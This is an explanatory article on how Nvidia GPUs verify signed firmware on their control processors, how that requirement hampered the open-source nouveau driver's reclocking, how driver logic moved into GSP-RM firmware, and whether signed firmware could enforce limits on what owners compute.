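# Nvidia's signed firmware and GPU security processors as a means of enforcing limits on use

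## How an Nvidia GPU checks its own control code

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that carries out many simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia first sold GPUs for drawing three-dimensional scenes, and companies now also use them to train and run AI models. Alongside the cores that calculate, an Nvidia GPU contains several small control processors that start the chip, manage its power and memory, and handle its security. The code on these processors is firmware, which runs inside the device and not on the computer's CPU. Since the Maxwell generation of 2014, the chip has granted privileges to firmware only after checking that it carries Nvidia's digital signature.

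An owner can therefore write any program for the computing cores but cannot replace the code that governs the chip. Nvidia still can, which makes signed firmware a candidate for enforcing use limits, which are technical restrictions on what, how much or where an owner may compute with a chip already sold. Whether it would work depends on details such as which code the chip checks, when it checks it, and what that code can observe and control.

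### Computing cores and control processors

A customer's program, whether it renders a game or trains a language model, runs on the GPU's streaming multiprocessors, repeated blocks that together hold the chip's thousands of arithmetic cores. The control processors do none of these calculations. On Ampere GPUs, which Nvidia launched in 2020, three control processors matter most here: the GPU System Processor (GSP), which initialises and manages the chip; SEC2, a security processor; and the PMU, which manages power.

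Nvidia publishes little about its GPUs' security processors. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) studied the security of the H100, a data-centre GPU from the Hopper generation, which followed Ampere. They complain that Nvidia's diagrams show the security processors but hardly explain what they do. The researchers had to infer the functions by intercepting traffic between the driver and the chip and comparing it with Nvidia's patents. For Ampere, the best public account is the Linux kernel documentation. Its writers worked from public drivers and documents, and they warn that the details may change.

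Many of the control processors are Falcons, microcontrollers that Nvidia designed. According to envytools, a collection of reverse-engineering notes on Nvidia hardware, Nvidia first built the Falcon to run the video decoder of a chip called G98, then reused it wherever a GPU needed a small processor. Newer units, including the GSP, can pair the Falcon with a core that uses RISC-V, an open instruction set.

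### Signatures, and why the first check sits in read-only memory

A chip can use a digital signature to check that a file of code comes from Nvidia and that nobody has altered it since. The signer first runs the file through a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. Changing a single bit produces an entirely different hash, and for a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The signer then combines the hash with a private key, which is a secret number, to make the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but the public key doesn't help them make new ones.

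RSA is a common scheme of this kind. Its public key is a pair of numbers (n, e), where n is the product of two large primes. The private key is a third number, d, which is easy to compute for someone who knows the primes and hopeless for anyone else. Leaving out some padding, the signature on a hash h is

s = hᵈ mod n

and the checker computes sᵉ mod n, which gives back h if the signature is genuine. It then hashes the file itself and compares the two values. On the Ampere chip that the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* takes as its example, each signature is 384 bytes long, or 3,072 bits, the size of n.

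The Linux kernel driver source file *Falcon microprocessor base support* lists AES as an alternative to RSA for authenticating firmware, though the driver uses only RSA. With AES, the same secret key creates and checks the authentication code, so the chip has to hold that key. If many chips share the key, someone who extracts it from one can forge firmware for all of them. With RSA, the chip can check signatures using a public key, which can't be used to forge them.

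A valid signature proves where code came from, but not that the code is free of mistakes. Signatures also do not expire, so a flawed version that Nvidia signed years ago still verifies. Rollback protection addresses this by making a chip refuse older firmware even if its signature is valid. Nvidia's post on the H100's security lists firmware revocation among the features added over the Turing and Ampere generations, and the Linux kernel driver suggests how this might work. A firmware image can carry several signatures with different version numbers, and the driver reads a version from the chip's fuses (tiny links that the manufacturer can burn once and never restore) to find the signature that the chip will accept. The fused version seems the likely means of revocation, since burning another fuse would leave the old signatures without a match.

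The check is itself code, so anyone who can replace it can make it accept anything. A second program that checks the first could be replaced in the same way, so the checking has to start with code that nobody can change. In practice, the manufacturer fixes this code in read-only memory when it makes the chip. Engineers call it the root of trust. Each later stage of start-up depends on the stage before it, an arrangement that *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes as a chain of trust. The manufacturer cannot correct a mistake in the read-only code once the chip is made.

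### The three modes of a Falcon

A Falcon has one small memory for instructions and another for data. A loading engine fills them from outside by direct memory access (DMA), without the CPU moving each byte. *Code/data xfers to/from external memory*, by envytools, lists three kinds of transfer: code in, data in and data out. The firmware comes from the computer's main memory or the GPU's video memory, and the natural time to check it is during loading.

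The next step depends on the mode. NVIDIA (2016) described three modes in a comment in the source code of nouveau, the open-source Linux driver for its GPUs, and the newer driver code assigns each a privilege level.

| Mode | Privilege level | What verifies the signature | What the code may reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-secure | 0 | Nothing; unsigned code can run | Some registers are off limits, and on some Falcons so is physical memory |
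| Light-secure | 2 | Heavy-secure code that is already running | More than non-secure code, less than heavy-secure code; the host computer can see part of the processor's state, which helps debugging |
| Heavy-secure | 3 | The Falcon's own hardware | Almost everything on the chip; the host can neither read nor write the processor's internal state |

Registers are small storage cells on a chip through which software sets a voltage, starts an engine or reads a temperature. This scheme gets most of its power from restricting which code can access which registers. According to Nvidia, firmware on chips sold to customers can access "useful (but sensitive) registers" only through secure boot.

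The sources disagree slightly about the lowest mode, non-secure. *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes non-secure code as "typically" signed, while the driver code and Nvidia's comment both describe non-secure as the mode for unsigned code. Both can be true if a non-secure image may have a signature but does not need one. Anyone can still write a program for a Falcon and run it, much as before Maxwell, but the program cannot access the registers that would make it worth writing.

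The host also cannot inspect the processor while it runs code in heavy-secure mode. Nvidia's list of features for Turing and Ampere includes encrypted firmware, so the owner may learn nothing from the file on disk either. This makes it harder for the owner to find a way around a use limit, but it also means the owner has to trust Nvidia's account of what the code does.

### Start-up on an Ampere GPU

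The start-up sequence on Ampere shows how the modes are used. Part of it finishes before the operating system loads a driver. The rest needs the host driver, the part of the GPU driver that runs on the computer's CPU. The kernel documentation describes the steps for nova-core, a newer open-source Linux driver.

1. After a reset, boot firmware on the GPU reads the VBIOS, the start-up firmware in a memory chip on the graphics card, and begins to start the control processors.
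2. One program in the VBIOS, FWSEC (short for "firmware security"), runs on the GSP in heavy-secure mode. It verifies further firmware from the same memory chip and loads it onto the PMU and SEC2, including the code that initialises the device.
3. The host driver now loads. It finds FWSEC in the VBIOS and has the GSP run it again, this time with a command called FRTS. The command reserves a protected stretch of video memory and places power-management data there.
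4. The driver points SEC2 to a program called Booter, and SEC2's loading engine copies it in from main memory. The driver also writes a few parameters for the boot ROM, the read-only code inside SEC2. They give the position of the signature, the processors on which Booter may run, and an identifier that leads to the right fuse.
5. The boot ROM verifies Booter's signature. If it is valid, Booter runs in heavy-secure mode.
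6. Booter checks the signature of GSP-RM, the large body of firmware that manages the GPU in normal operation, and starts it on the GSP in light-secure mode.

From then on, GSP-RM, which contains much of the driver's logic, runs the chip. In steps 4 to 6, read-only code on SEC2 verifies Booter, which then verifies GSP-RM.

SEC2 still needs its own runtime firmware, which also runs in light-secure mode. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the CPU cannot load light-secure code. GSP-RM cannot load it either, because starting such code requires heavy-secure privileges. The GSP therefore suspends GSP-RM, runs heavy-secure code that loads the firmware onto SEC2, and then resumes GSP-RM.

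The protected memory in step 3 prevents an attacker from swapping a file after the chip has verified it but before the chip starts it. Software on the host cannot write to this region. In the Maxwell-era procedure that NVIDIA described in 2016, the driver packs all the light-secure firmware and its signatures into one bundle. A heavy-secure program, usually running on the PMU, first places the write-protected region around the bundle, then checks the signatures and switches the other Falcons into light-secure mode. When this is done, no Falcon stays in heavy-secure mode. On Ampere the corresponding region is called WPR2, and *VBIOS*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes it as accessible only to heavy-secure code.

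Much depends on FWSEC, which is stored in a memory chip that an owner can rewrite. However, an altered copy would fail the signature check and could not enter the heavy-secure mode that FWSEC needs to do its work. The kernel's developers say they do not know why the VBIOS holds two FWSEC partitions.

The host driver delivers Booter and GSP-RM and triggers the steps, but it cannot change what it delivers. An owner can withhold the firmware, which leaves the GPU without its management firmware, or keep delivering an older version. The second option is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to impose a use limit on chips already in the field through a firmware update, because the owner can decline the update unless something makes the old version unusable.

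Attackers can also try to bypass the check physically. Nvidia's list for Turing and Ampere includes countermeasures against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs the chip's voltage or clock for an instant so that the processor skips an instruction, ideally the one that compares two hashes. Hopper and its successor Blackwell use the same principle, but another control processor, the Foundation Security Processor, boots first and does the verifying.

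### Programs that need no signature

None of this applies to the programs that customers run. In CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computing on GPUs, a program for the computing cores is called a kernel (unrelated to the Linux kernel). A compiler first turns it into PTX, an assembly language for an idealised GPU, and then into a cubin, the binary for a particular model. The driver includes a PTX compiler, so the second step can wait until the program starts on the user's machine. The first step does not require Nvidia's tools. Nvidia's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* names OpenAI's Triton as an outside compiler that produces PTX and says programmers can also write PTX by hand.

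The loading functions support this. In NVIDIA's *Module Management*, a chapter of the CUDA manual, the function that loads a program from a file accepts a cubin or a PTX file, and the PTX may be "handwritten". The function has no parameter for a signature. Its listed errors include invalid PTX, an unsupported PTX version, a missing binary for the GPU and a lack of memory, but not a missing or false signature. These omissions alone would be weak evidence. The acceptance of handwritten PTX is much stronger evidence, since Nvidia cannot have signed a file the user has just written.

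The signing and attestation in the H100's confidential computing mode do not restrict which programs a customer can run. In this mode, the hardware protects the customer's code and data from the operator of the machine. NVIDIA explains that the driver encrypts and signs CUDA kernels before they cross the connection between CPU and GPU. The driver signs whatever program the customer supplies, using keys it has just agreed with the GPU, to stop tampering on the way. Nertney and Mandakolathur, whose stated goal is that users' existing kernels should work without changes, also write that CUDA programs may run only after attestation has succeeded. Attestation is a signed report by which a chip proves its identity and which firmware it is running, so this requirement applies to the chip and its software, not to the customer's program.

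The signature requirement thus gives Nvidia control of the chip's management code but does not by itself restrict the workload. The GSP handles initialisation and resources for the whole chip, so its firmware could slow or stop a program without reading the program's code. But a signature check alone cannot enforce a rule such as "no training runs above a certain size". Someone would have to write firmware that recognises a large training run from outside the program.

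### Five abilities that a use limit needs

A simple limit would let a chip perform a fixed amount of computation before its owner must renew a permit. To enforce this limit against an unwilling owner, the system as a whole needs five abilities, and the boot chain provides some of them much better than others.

1. It must authenticate code. Otherwise the owner replaces the firmware that contains the limit. Ampere does this well on paper, with the reservation that it must also turn away signed versions from before the limit existed.
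2. It must identify the chip, or one permit would serve a thousand GPUs. Checking firmware signatures does not provide this, since every chip of a model can hold the same public key. The H100 adds it: according to NVIDIA, each one has a unique private key in its fuses.
3. It must observe use. Nvidia GPUs have hardware performance counters that measure running code, which would be an obvious starting point. Nertney and Mandakolathur point out that such counters could also betray what a customer is doing, and in full confidential mode Nvidia switches them off. A limit that relies on them would collide with a privacy feature that Nvidia sells.
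4. It must keep time or count, in a way that survives a reset and that the owner cannot wind back. The documented Ampere sequence contains no trusted clock and no meter. The one lasting record it consults is the fused firmware version, which has nothing to do with how much the chip has computed.
5. It must act on a breach. The boot chain has a single sanction, which is to deny privileges to code without a valid signature, and it applies only when firmware loads. Slowing or halting a chip in the middle of a job would fall to firmware that is already running, most plausibly GSP-RM, and only if Nvidia had written and signed that function beforehand.

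## The 2014 signature requirement and the nouveau driver

Nouveau began as a reverse-engineering project without Nvidia's help. Its developers preferred to run firmware they had written themselves, so Nvidia's decision to require signed firmware affected them directly. Their case shows how much an owner loses when the chip denies privileges to unsigned code, and how long the loss can last.

### Ritger's message and the replies

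On 26 September 2014, Andy Ritger of Nvidia announced on nouveau's public mailing list that certain functions on Maxwell chips would be open only to Falcon firmware signed by Nvidia (Ritger 2014, *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security*). He called the restricted set "pretty small" but expected it to grow slowly with future hardware generations, and he suspected that the decision would not be popular. He also offered to publish Nvidia's firmware files separately from its driver, under terms that would let nouveau redistribute them.

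Ritger linked to a short Nvidia document on the changes. A reader's comment under Slashdot's *NVIDIA Begins Requiring Signed GPU Firmware Images* lists the locked functions as the flash memory, the fuses, the thermal sensors and, for some Falcons, access to physical memory. The comment is weak evidence, but it fits Ritger's description of a small set. The commenter thought the restrictions were reasonable so far.

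The developers reacted calmly. Peres (2014) replied that they had been wondering the day before which operations the new chips blocked. Skeggs (2014), nouveau's main kernel developer, called the change "rather inconvenient and frustrating" and worried that nouveau might no longer be able to run its own code on FECS and GPCCS, two Falcons inside the graphics engine that could reach almost nothing outside it anyway. Skeggs also worried that Nvidia might supply "crippled" firmware containing less than the version in its own driver.

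Ritger answered the same day that he knew of no restriction on FECS and GPCCS but would check. He thought it reasonable for nouveau to keep using its own firmware until something specific prevented it. He did not expect Nvidia to release crippled files, since it would rather publish the exact files it had already tested with its own driver. He also expected the nouveau developers to find any holes in the signature scheme.

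### Firmware before and after the check

Before the change, the hardware did not check who had written a Falcon's firmware, so nouveau could use its own or Nvidia's. Skeggs described Nvidia's files for the graphics engine as a "last resort" until the developers got their own working.

Nvidia released the first Maxwell chip, the GM107, in February 2014 and sold it in the GTX 750. According to *Status Report* (Courbot and Peres, 2015), nouveau first accelerated graphics on it in March 2014 with Nvidia's firmware, and the developers released an open-source replacement for that firmware in April 2015. They also had fan control working by October 2014. The GM107 came before the signature requirement, which the second-generation Maxwell chips, sold as the GTX 900 series, enforced.

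On those chips, a Falcon can still run firmware that Nvidia hasn't signed, but only in the restricted non-secure mode. Other drivers could still technically use Nvidia's signed firmware, because the signature is valid no matter who loads the file. Courbot (2016), in *nouveau*, noted that signed files shipped with two consumer devices, Nvidia's SHIELD TV and Google's Pixel C, already worked on a Jetson TX1, an Nvidia developer board.

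The signature check stopped nouveau's developers from replacing Nvidia's firmware, and copyright and undocumented interfaces made it hard to reuse. Ritger had warned that Nvidia's engineers changed the firmware with each driver release and did not promise compatibility with older versions. The licence was also a problem. In *Nouveau Status update*, Herbst and Peres (2017) complained that nouveau could not redistribute the signed firmware, even though it was publicly accessible.

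### Waiting for the graphics files

The GTX 900 cards went on sale in the month of Ritger's message. By December 2014 nouveau could drive a monitor from them but could not use their graphics engine. The engine depends on FECS, which handles context switching (saving the state of one program's graphics work and loading another's), and the signature requirement turned out to cover FECS after all.

Softpedia's *Nvidia in Hot Linux Water Again* quotes a developer it identifies as Dave Airlie, who says he spent a long time looking for a way to do context switching without signed firmware. He concluded that the restrictions "go beyond what'd be necessary to protect the host from malicious firmware".

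Alexandre Courbot, an Nvidia developer, wrote the code that nouveau needed to load the signed firmware, and posted a revised version in January 2016, before the files for desktop cards were public. Nvidia released those files in February 2016, almost seventeen months after Ritger's message. Phoronix's *NVIDIA's Signed Firmware Blobs Land In Linux-Firmware Git* lists files for the GM200, GM204 and GM206, which are the GTX 900 chips, and for the GM20B in the Tegra X1, a chip for mobile devices. The files went into linux-firmware, a public collection of firmware for Linux drivers. Nouveau added support for them in March, in time for Linux 4.6.

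The release covered only the graphics engine. The table of firmware to load in *drm/nouveau/secboot/gm200* (Courbot, 2016) has just two working entries, FECS and GPCCS. The code also reserves an identifier for the PMU, the Falcon that manages power, but lists no firmware for it to run in normal operation. Nouveau used the PMU only to run the signed loader that checks the FECS and GPCCS firmware.

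According to *Status Report* (Herbst, Pitoiset and colleagues, 2016), the FECS firmware made 2D, 3D and video acceleration possible, but without the PMU firmware, nouveau could not manage the fan, change clock speeds efficiently while the card was running, or cut power to idle parts of the chip.

The same happened with Pascal, the next generation. In July 2016 Nvidia released graphics files for the GP100, which was then available only in a GPU costing about $10,000. Owners of the ordinary GTX 1000 cards had to wait about a year from launch, by Herbst and Peres's estimate. When they wrote in 2017, one Pascal chip still had no graphics files, and no Pascal chip had signed PMU firmware for nouveau.

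### Fans and clock speeds

A GPU starts at low clock speeds, and the driver raises them when there is work to do. The nouveau developers call this reclocking. The benchmark *Nouveau 4.4 RC GTX 780 Ti* used a card from Kepler, the generation before Maxwell. Kepler cards required no signatures. The card started with its core at 324 MHz and its memory at 648 MHz. Nouveau reclocked them to 1,202 and 7,000 MHz, nearly four and eleven times as fast.

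Fan control was an obstacle to running second-generation Maxwell chips at higher speeds under nouveau, because a faster chip gives off more heat and the driver must be able to speed up the fan. Ritger (2017), in *Addressing the problem of noisy GPUs under Nouveau*, explained that at power-on the VBIOS loads a small program onto the PMU, which does basic fan management until other code replaces it. On older cards, nouveau could replace it with its own firmware. On the GTX 900 series, only signed firmware can control the fan.

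Nouveau could apparently still change clock speeds. In 2016 Karol Herbst, a nouveau developer, updated a set of 32 patches for manually raising the speed of GTX 900 chips. Phoronix's *GeForce GTX 900 Series Re-Clocking Patches Updated By Karol Herbst* reported that they were meant only for laptops, fanless cards and cards with externally controlled fans, where the GPU did not have to regulate its own cooling. This left out most desktop cards, so a seemingly minor restriction on fan control had kept them near their start-up speed.

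The April 2017 benchmark *GTX 1000 Series Nouveau Pascal* measured the result by comparing nouveau with Nvidia's driver, version 381.09, on the same cards. The figures below are frames per second at 1920 × 1080.

| Card | Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, nouveau | Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, Nvidia | Portal, nouveau | Portal, Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1050 | 10.98 | 200.28 | 20.43 | 397.20 |
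| GTX 1060 | 23.57 | 294.30 | 39.37 | 684.47 |
| GTX 1070 | 32.67 | 293.37 | 60.47 | 902.00 |
| GTX 1080 | 31.66 | 294.78 | 56.33 | 1,117.08 |

The GTX 1060 ran Counter-Strike about a twelfth as fast with nouveau as with Nvidia's driver. A GTX 1080 on nouveau ran less than a sixth as fast as the much cheaper GTX 1050 on Nvidia's driver. With Nvidia's driver, the three faster cards all reached about 294 frames per second in Counter-Strike, which suggests that another part of the system was limiting them, so Portal is a better measure of the gap between the drivers. In Portal, the GTX 1080 was almost twenty times as fast with Nvidia's driver as with nouveau.

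Phoronix's *Trying Out Nouveau's Accelerated Pascal Support With DRM-Next, Mesa 17.2-dev* attributed the gap to the lack of reclocking. That probably explains most of the gap, but not all of it. The test did not separate the effect of clock speed from that of driver quality, and the Kepler card's clocks would not fully account for a factor of twenty.

### Maxwell, Pascal and Volta today

The missing PMU firmware never became available in a form that nouveau could use. As of September 2026, nouveau's status page still gives "little hope" of reclocking second-generation Maxwell, Pascal and Volta cards, because the firmware needs Nvidia's signature to get the necessary access. The GTX 750, which is exempt from the signature requirement, can still be reclocked manually. Turing and later cards change speed automatically using signed firmware on the GSP, which the three older generations cannot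 use.

Other parts of nouveau have kept improving. In April 2025 the project enabled its driver for Vulkan, a modern graphics interface, on Maxwell, Pascal and Volta, though these chips still mostly run at a fraction of their full speed.

Owners of these boards have always been able to get full speed from Nvidia's own driver. NVIDIA's *Version 550.144.03(Linux)/553.62(Windows)*, a set of release notes, still lists boards from all three generations as supported, but Nvidia has since made its 580 series the last to support them. An owner who wants a current driver is left with nouveau, so the end of Nvidia's support makes an old restriction more limiting even though the chip hasn't changed.

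### Why Nvidia did it

Nvidia chose to require signatures, and then separately chose not to give nouveau a signed PMU file. Its reasons for requiring signatures do not explain why it did not provide the file.

Nvidia's plausible commercial reason for the requirement, according to PC Perspective's *NVIDIA gives Nouveau the boot again* (2015), was to stop people from modifying slower cards to pass as new Maxwell models. The report is second-hand, but this kind of fraud was familiar. Slashdot readers described sellers who rewrote an old GT 440's firmware so that the card identified itself as a GTX 660. Nvidia probably also wanted to protect the hardware, since bad firmware could overheat a chip or burn the wrong fuse. Limiting a Falcon's access to physical memory also protects the computer, because a compromised Falcon could otherwise read other programs' data.

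None of this is a reason to withhold PMU firmware that Nvidia has written and signed. That firmware would contain whatever temperature limits Nvidia chose, and it would not let a fraudster run altered code.

Release engineering better explains why Nvidia withheld the firmware. Courbot and Peres wrote in 2015 that Nvidia had to convert its firmware to a suitable format and adapt its internal policy, because its firmware and driver were closely tied while the Linux kernel needs a stable interface. This plausibly explains a delay of seventeen months, but it is less convincing for firmware that was still missing a decade later, particularly since Herbst and colleagues said in 2016 that nouveau could live with changing interfaces. They asked for documentation, early access to hardware under non-disclosure agreements, and the right to redistribute firmware on release day. They warned that without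 these, the community would shrink as the driver became irrelevant to users.

Critics saw Nvidia as closing its hardware to open-source software, and the nouveau developers had grounds for complaint. By 2017 Courbot had left Nvidia, communication was "mostly down", and the company preferred to develop its own open-source driver, nvgpu. Herbst and Peres reported that Nvidia didn't answer their most important requests until weeks later, when code more complete than they had wanted appeared in nvgpu.

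The effect on owners with slow cards was the same whatever Nvidia's motive, but low priority seems a likelier explanation than a plan to sabotage nouveau. Nvidia had offered documentation in 2013, paid Courbot to write nouveau's loading code, and later published hardware documents covering the affected generations.

### A limit without a command

Nvidia held the signing key, the Falcons' hardware checked signatures, and nouveau lacked the signed firmware it needed to reclock the cards. Nvidia never sent the cards an instruction to slow down. This kind of restriction needs no network connection or cooperation from the owner, and the owner cannot avoid it by refusing an update. Twelve years after Ritger's message, nouveau's developers still had no general way to reclock the cards.

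However, the signature requirement has to be in the chip when it is sold. Nvidia could not use this method on the GTX 750, where unsigned firmware already had the access it needed. Withholding signed firmware also works only until the vendor publishes it. The February 2016 graphics firmware is in a public repository, and anyone can still load it unless rollback protection blocks that version.

The signature requirement is a very coarse limit on use. Nouveau could not control the fan whether the owner was playing a game or running a scientific calculation, and an owner who installed Nvidia's driver got full speed for either. The signed files did not distinguish between owners either, since firmware taken from a SHIELD TV worked on someone else's Jetson board.

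## Moving driver logic into the GPU System Processor

On the GTX 900 cards, the signature requirement covered a few small programs, while most of the driver's logic still ran on the computer's CPU. Nvidia has since moved much of that logic onto the GPU, into signed firmware called GSP-RM. This gave nouveau working clock control on newer cards and extended the signature requirement to far more of the driver's logic.

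### From small Falcon programs to a 34 MB file

In 2016 Nvidia announced that it was working on a RISC-V replacement for the Falcon, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Unlocks GPU System Processor (GSP) for Improved System Performance* (2022). The GSP, which first appeared in Turing GPUs, has a RISC-V core, though Nvidia continued to use Falcons.

The firmware for the new core came later. In July 2021 the threedots.ovh blog post *NVIDIA GSP Firmware* described gsp.bin, a file in recent Linux drivers. It was a 34 MB RISC-V program with code for Turing, Ampere and the generation after Ampere, and its version number matched the driver's. Falcon programs are much smaller. A later threedots.ovh survey of Nvidia's drivers listed the PMU firmware for Xavier, an Nvidia chip for embedded devices, at 95 KB. The blogger thought this arrangement might help an open-source driver, since all the code left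 on the CPU could then be open.

Nvidia enabled the firmware gradually. Driver 510.39, released in January 2022, used it by default on a few products, mainly data-centre accelerators. Nvidia wrote in its documentation that it used the firmware for speed, because a processor inside the GPU can reach the hardware with less delay than the CPU can.

On 11 May 2022 Nvidia published the source code of its Linux kernel modules, beginning with driver R515. A kernel module is code that Linux loads into its core, where it has full access to the machine. In the announcement, reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Releases Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules* (2022), Nvidia called the modules ready for production on Turing and Ampere data-centre GPUs, but only "alpha quality" on consumer and workstation cards. The parts of the driver that run outside the kernel, including CUDA, stayed closed. Nvidia also said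 the code did not follow Linux's design conventions and was not a candidate for the official kernel.

These open modules work only on GPUs with a GSP, which Nvidia says is why they cannot support anything older than Turing. The firmware therefore came first, and Nvidia could open the host code because so much of the driver no longer had to run on the host.

By July 2024 Nvidia considered the open modules at least as fast as the closed ones and made them the default from driver R560. It recommended them for Turing, Ampere, Ada Lovelace (the generation of the RTX 40 cards) and Hopper. They became the only option on Blackwell and on Grace Hopper, which joins a Hopper GPU to an Nvidia CPU.

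### A clock change before and after the move

Nvidia calls the central part of its driver the Resource Manager (RM). According to an Nvidia note quoted in Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*, it consists of CPU-RM on the host and GSP-RM on the GPU. The two share work such as changing the clock speed.

Before the move, the whole Resource Manager ran on the CPU. To speed up the chip, the host driver chose a higher clock and a suitable voltage, then either wrote the new values to the chip's registers or had firmware on the PMU do it. The driver's code had to specify which registers to change and in what order.

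With GSP-RM, the host driver puts a message in a queue in memory that both the CPU and the GSP can access. GSP-RM reads the message, works out the settings, changes the registers and sends back a reply. This is a remote procedure call, in which a program on one processor calls a function that runs on another and gets back the result. The host may not need to send a message for routine changes, since Turing and later cards adjust their speed automatically under nouveau once GSP-RM is running.

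The host driver can therefore contain much less detail about the chip. According to Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver*, the project page of a newer open driver, most of the hardware internals that nouveau had to reverse engineer are now in the GSP firmware. The host also has less control over the chip. It used to set the clock itself, but now it sends a request that GSP-RM can reject.

### What the module sizes can prove

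In 2022 threedots.ovh compared the main binary component of Nvidia's closed and open kernel modules. It was about 44 MB in the closed module and 6.3 MB in the open one, as compiled by Nvidia. The difference of about 38 MB is close to the size of the GSP firmware in the same driver release, 39 MB, which suggests that Nvidia may have moved the missing code from the host driver into the firmware.

The close match is misleading. The closed module also supports Maxwell, Pascal and Volta, which the open one does not, and it includes firmware for the GPU's other processors. It can also run newer cards without GSP-RM, so it still contains the code to do GSP-RM's work on the CPU. Nvidia made the open module small by publishing a version that supports only the GSP, and did not have to remove anything from the closed module to do so.

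The size of the firmware file is also a poor measure. Its table of contents, which threedots.ovh also printed, lists about 9.7 million bytes of executable code for the Resource Manager and about 29 million bytes of data, so only a quarter of the file is Resource Manager code. Even the size of that code can't be compared directly with the size of the host modules, because the same program takes up different amounts of space when compiled for RISC-V and for an ordinary PC processor.

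The open module is too small to contain everything in the closed one, but we cannot tell from the sizes which functions moved. The drivers' behaviour is better evidence of that. Nvidia's open modules do not work without GSP-RM, and nouveau gained functions it had lacked for years by loading the same firmware.

### Nouveau with GSP-RM

When Nvidia released its open modules, it pointed out that nouveau could use the same firmware to manage clocks and temperature. Ben Skeggs, nouveau's long-time maintainer, posted patches for this in September 2023 and then stepped down. Dave Airlie finished the work, and Phoronix's *Nouveau NVIDIA GSP Firmware Support Merged For Linux 6.7* reported its inclusion in the kernel. Airlie explained that the firmware takes over nearly all of the GPU's initialisation and power management. At first nouveau used the firmware by default only on Ada Lovelace cards, and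 owners of Turing and Ampere cards had to turn it on with a setting.

Nouveau's developers only had to load GSP-RM to get reclocking on these cards. It did the job of the PMU firmware missing on the older cards, as well as many other tasks.

The first GSP files for nouveau covered Turing, Ampere and Ada Lovelace and added 62 MB to linux-firmware. Phoronix compared this with about 80 MB for all of AMD's GPU firmware there, which goes back more than a decade.

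A more serious problem is that the format of the messages between host and firmware can change with every driver release. Nvidia avoids this problem by shipping its own driver and firmware together and requiring their versions to match, but nouveau ships with the Linux kernel on a different schedule. Its developers therefore wrote their code for the firmware from driver R535 and intended to keep using it for as long as possible. To support newer hardware, they would have to adapt nouveau to a later release and add another large set of files. Ritger had warned of such changes in 2014, and the move to the GSP made nouveau depend on Nvidia's firmware for much more.

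Small mistakes in the start-up sequence can also stop a card from working. Nouveau gained support for Blackwell in Linux 6.16, according to daily.dev. A later fix made nouveau prepare a FWSEC program at start-up that the newer GPUs do not need, and several RTX 50 owners' computers froze while booting. Phoronix's *Linux 6.19-rc5 To Fix Broken Nouveau Driver With Newer NVIDIA GPUs* reported that Airlie corrected this during the development of Linux 6.19.

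Nvidia now contributes to nouveau directly. In February 2026 it posted patches to support the GA100, the Ampere chip in its A100 data-centre GPU, according to PenguinPulse's *NVIDIA Posts Open-Source Nouveau GSP Driver Support for GA100 GPU* (2026). The chip was almost six years old by then. Phoronix reported that the support would arrive with Linux 7.2. The Linux kernel (2026) commit log for 28 May lists a further change by Timur Tabi of Nvidia. Nouveau can run other Ampere chips and Turing chips with or without GSP-RM, but the GA100 requires it.

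Nvidia's official driver is still a better way to use a recent Nvidia card than Nouveau. Phoronix's *Nouveau vs. NVIDIA R595 Linux Driver For Workstation Graphics Performance* (2026) put the official driver ahead in workstation graphics tests in May 2026.

### Nova, a driver built around the firmware

Much of nouveau's code deals with hardware from before the GSP. Nouveau's maintainers concluded that a new driver for GSP-based cards would be simpler to write and maintain, so they began Nova, which supports only Turing and later GPUs. They are writing it in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent many common memory errors.

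One of Nova's two main parts, Nova-core, starts the GSP and exchanges messages with it. The other provides the standard Linux graphics interfaces. The first version, submitted for Linux 6.15 in 2025, had about 1,200 lines. About 700 were Rust code, and most of the rest were a to-do list. Phoronix's *The New Rust-Written NVIDIA "NOVA" Driver Submitted Ahead Of Linux 6.15* called it a skeleton with no practical use yet.

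By October 2026 Nova could start the GSP firmware on GPUs from Turing to Blackwell and perform some basic functions. Danilo Krummrich of Red Hat and John Hubbard of Nvidia reported this at a Linux developers' conference in Prague, according to IlSoftware.it's *NVIDIA vuole cambiare completamente i driver Linux*. Nova still needed support for CUDA and Vulkan compute, as well as extended display functions. The long-term plan is for Nova to replace both nouveau and Nvidia's open modules. Programs written for Nvidia's existing kernel interface will need changes to work with Nova.

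The firmware interface is also still changing. For the same conference, *Nova GPU & DRM Rust Workshop* (Krummrich and Hubbard, 2026) proposed discussing how the GSP's interfaces should develop, including a new set of interfaces.

Even removing the driver has been difficult. In the May 2026 *gpu* thread on the Linux kernel mailing list (LKML), Nova's developers explained that the GSP could keep running after the host driver had gone and might still access memory that Linux needed to reuse. The protected memory region from start-up also stayed in place, so the driver could not start the firmware again without resetting the GPU. On Blackwell, a fault in the VBIOS sometimes made the reset fail until the owner restarted the computer. The new patches shut the GSP down properly, except on Blackwell, where that work was still to come.

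### More open code and a larger closed program

Owners of recent cards can now read and change Nvidia's host modules, and Nvidia's closed code no longer has to run inside the Linux kernel, where a fault can bring down the whole machine. Nouveau can also reclock these cards. In Phoronix's *NVIDIA Has Been Supplying NDA'ed Docs To Red Hat*, Airlie writes that "NVIDIA are getting friendlier." He says that Nvidia gave Red Hat a lot of information under non-disclosure agreements and that he used it to add Blackwell support to NVK, an open Vulkan driver. The public cannot read the documents Nvidia supplied.

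Critics object that Nvidia has only moved its closed code. Phoronix listed "more closed-source blobs" as a drawback of nouveau's new support. Threedots.ovh observed that moving a large part of the driver to the GPU let Nvidia keep closed code out of the Linux kernel without publishing that part.

Nvidia scrambled the function names in its old closed driver to hinder reverse engineering, but an owner could still patch the driver or write a replacement and run it on the same CPU. GSP-RM gives owners much less freedom. The 2022 firmware file was evidently not encrypted as a whole, because threedots.ovh could list its sections and identify the processor it was for. An expert could study some of it but could not run a changed copy.

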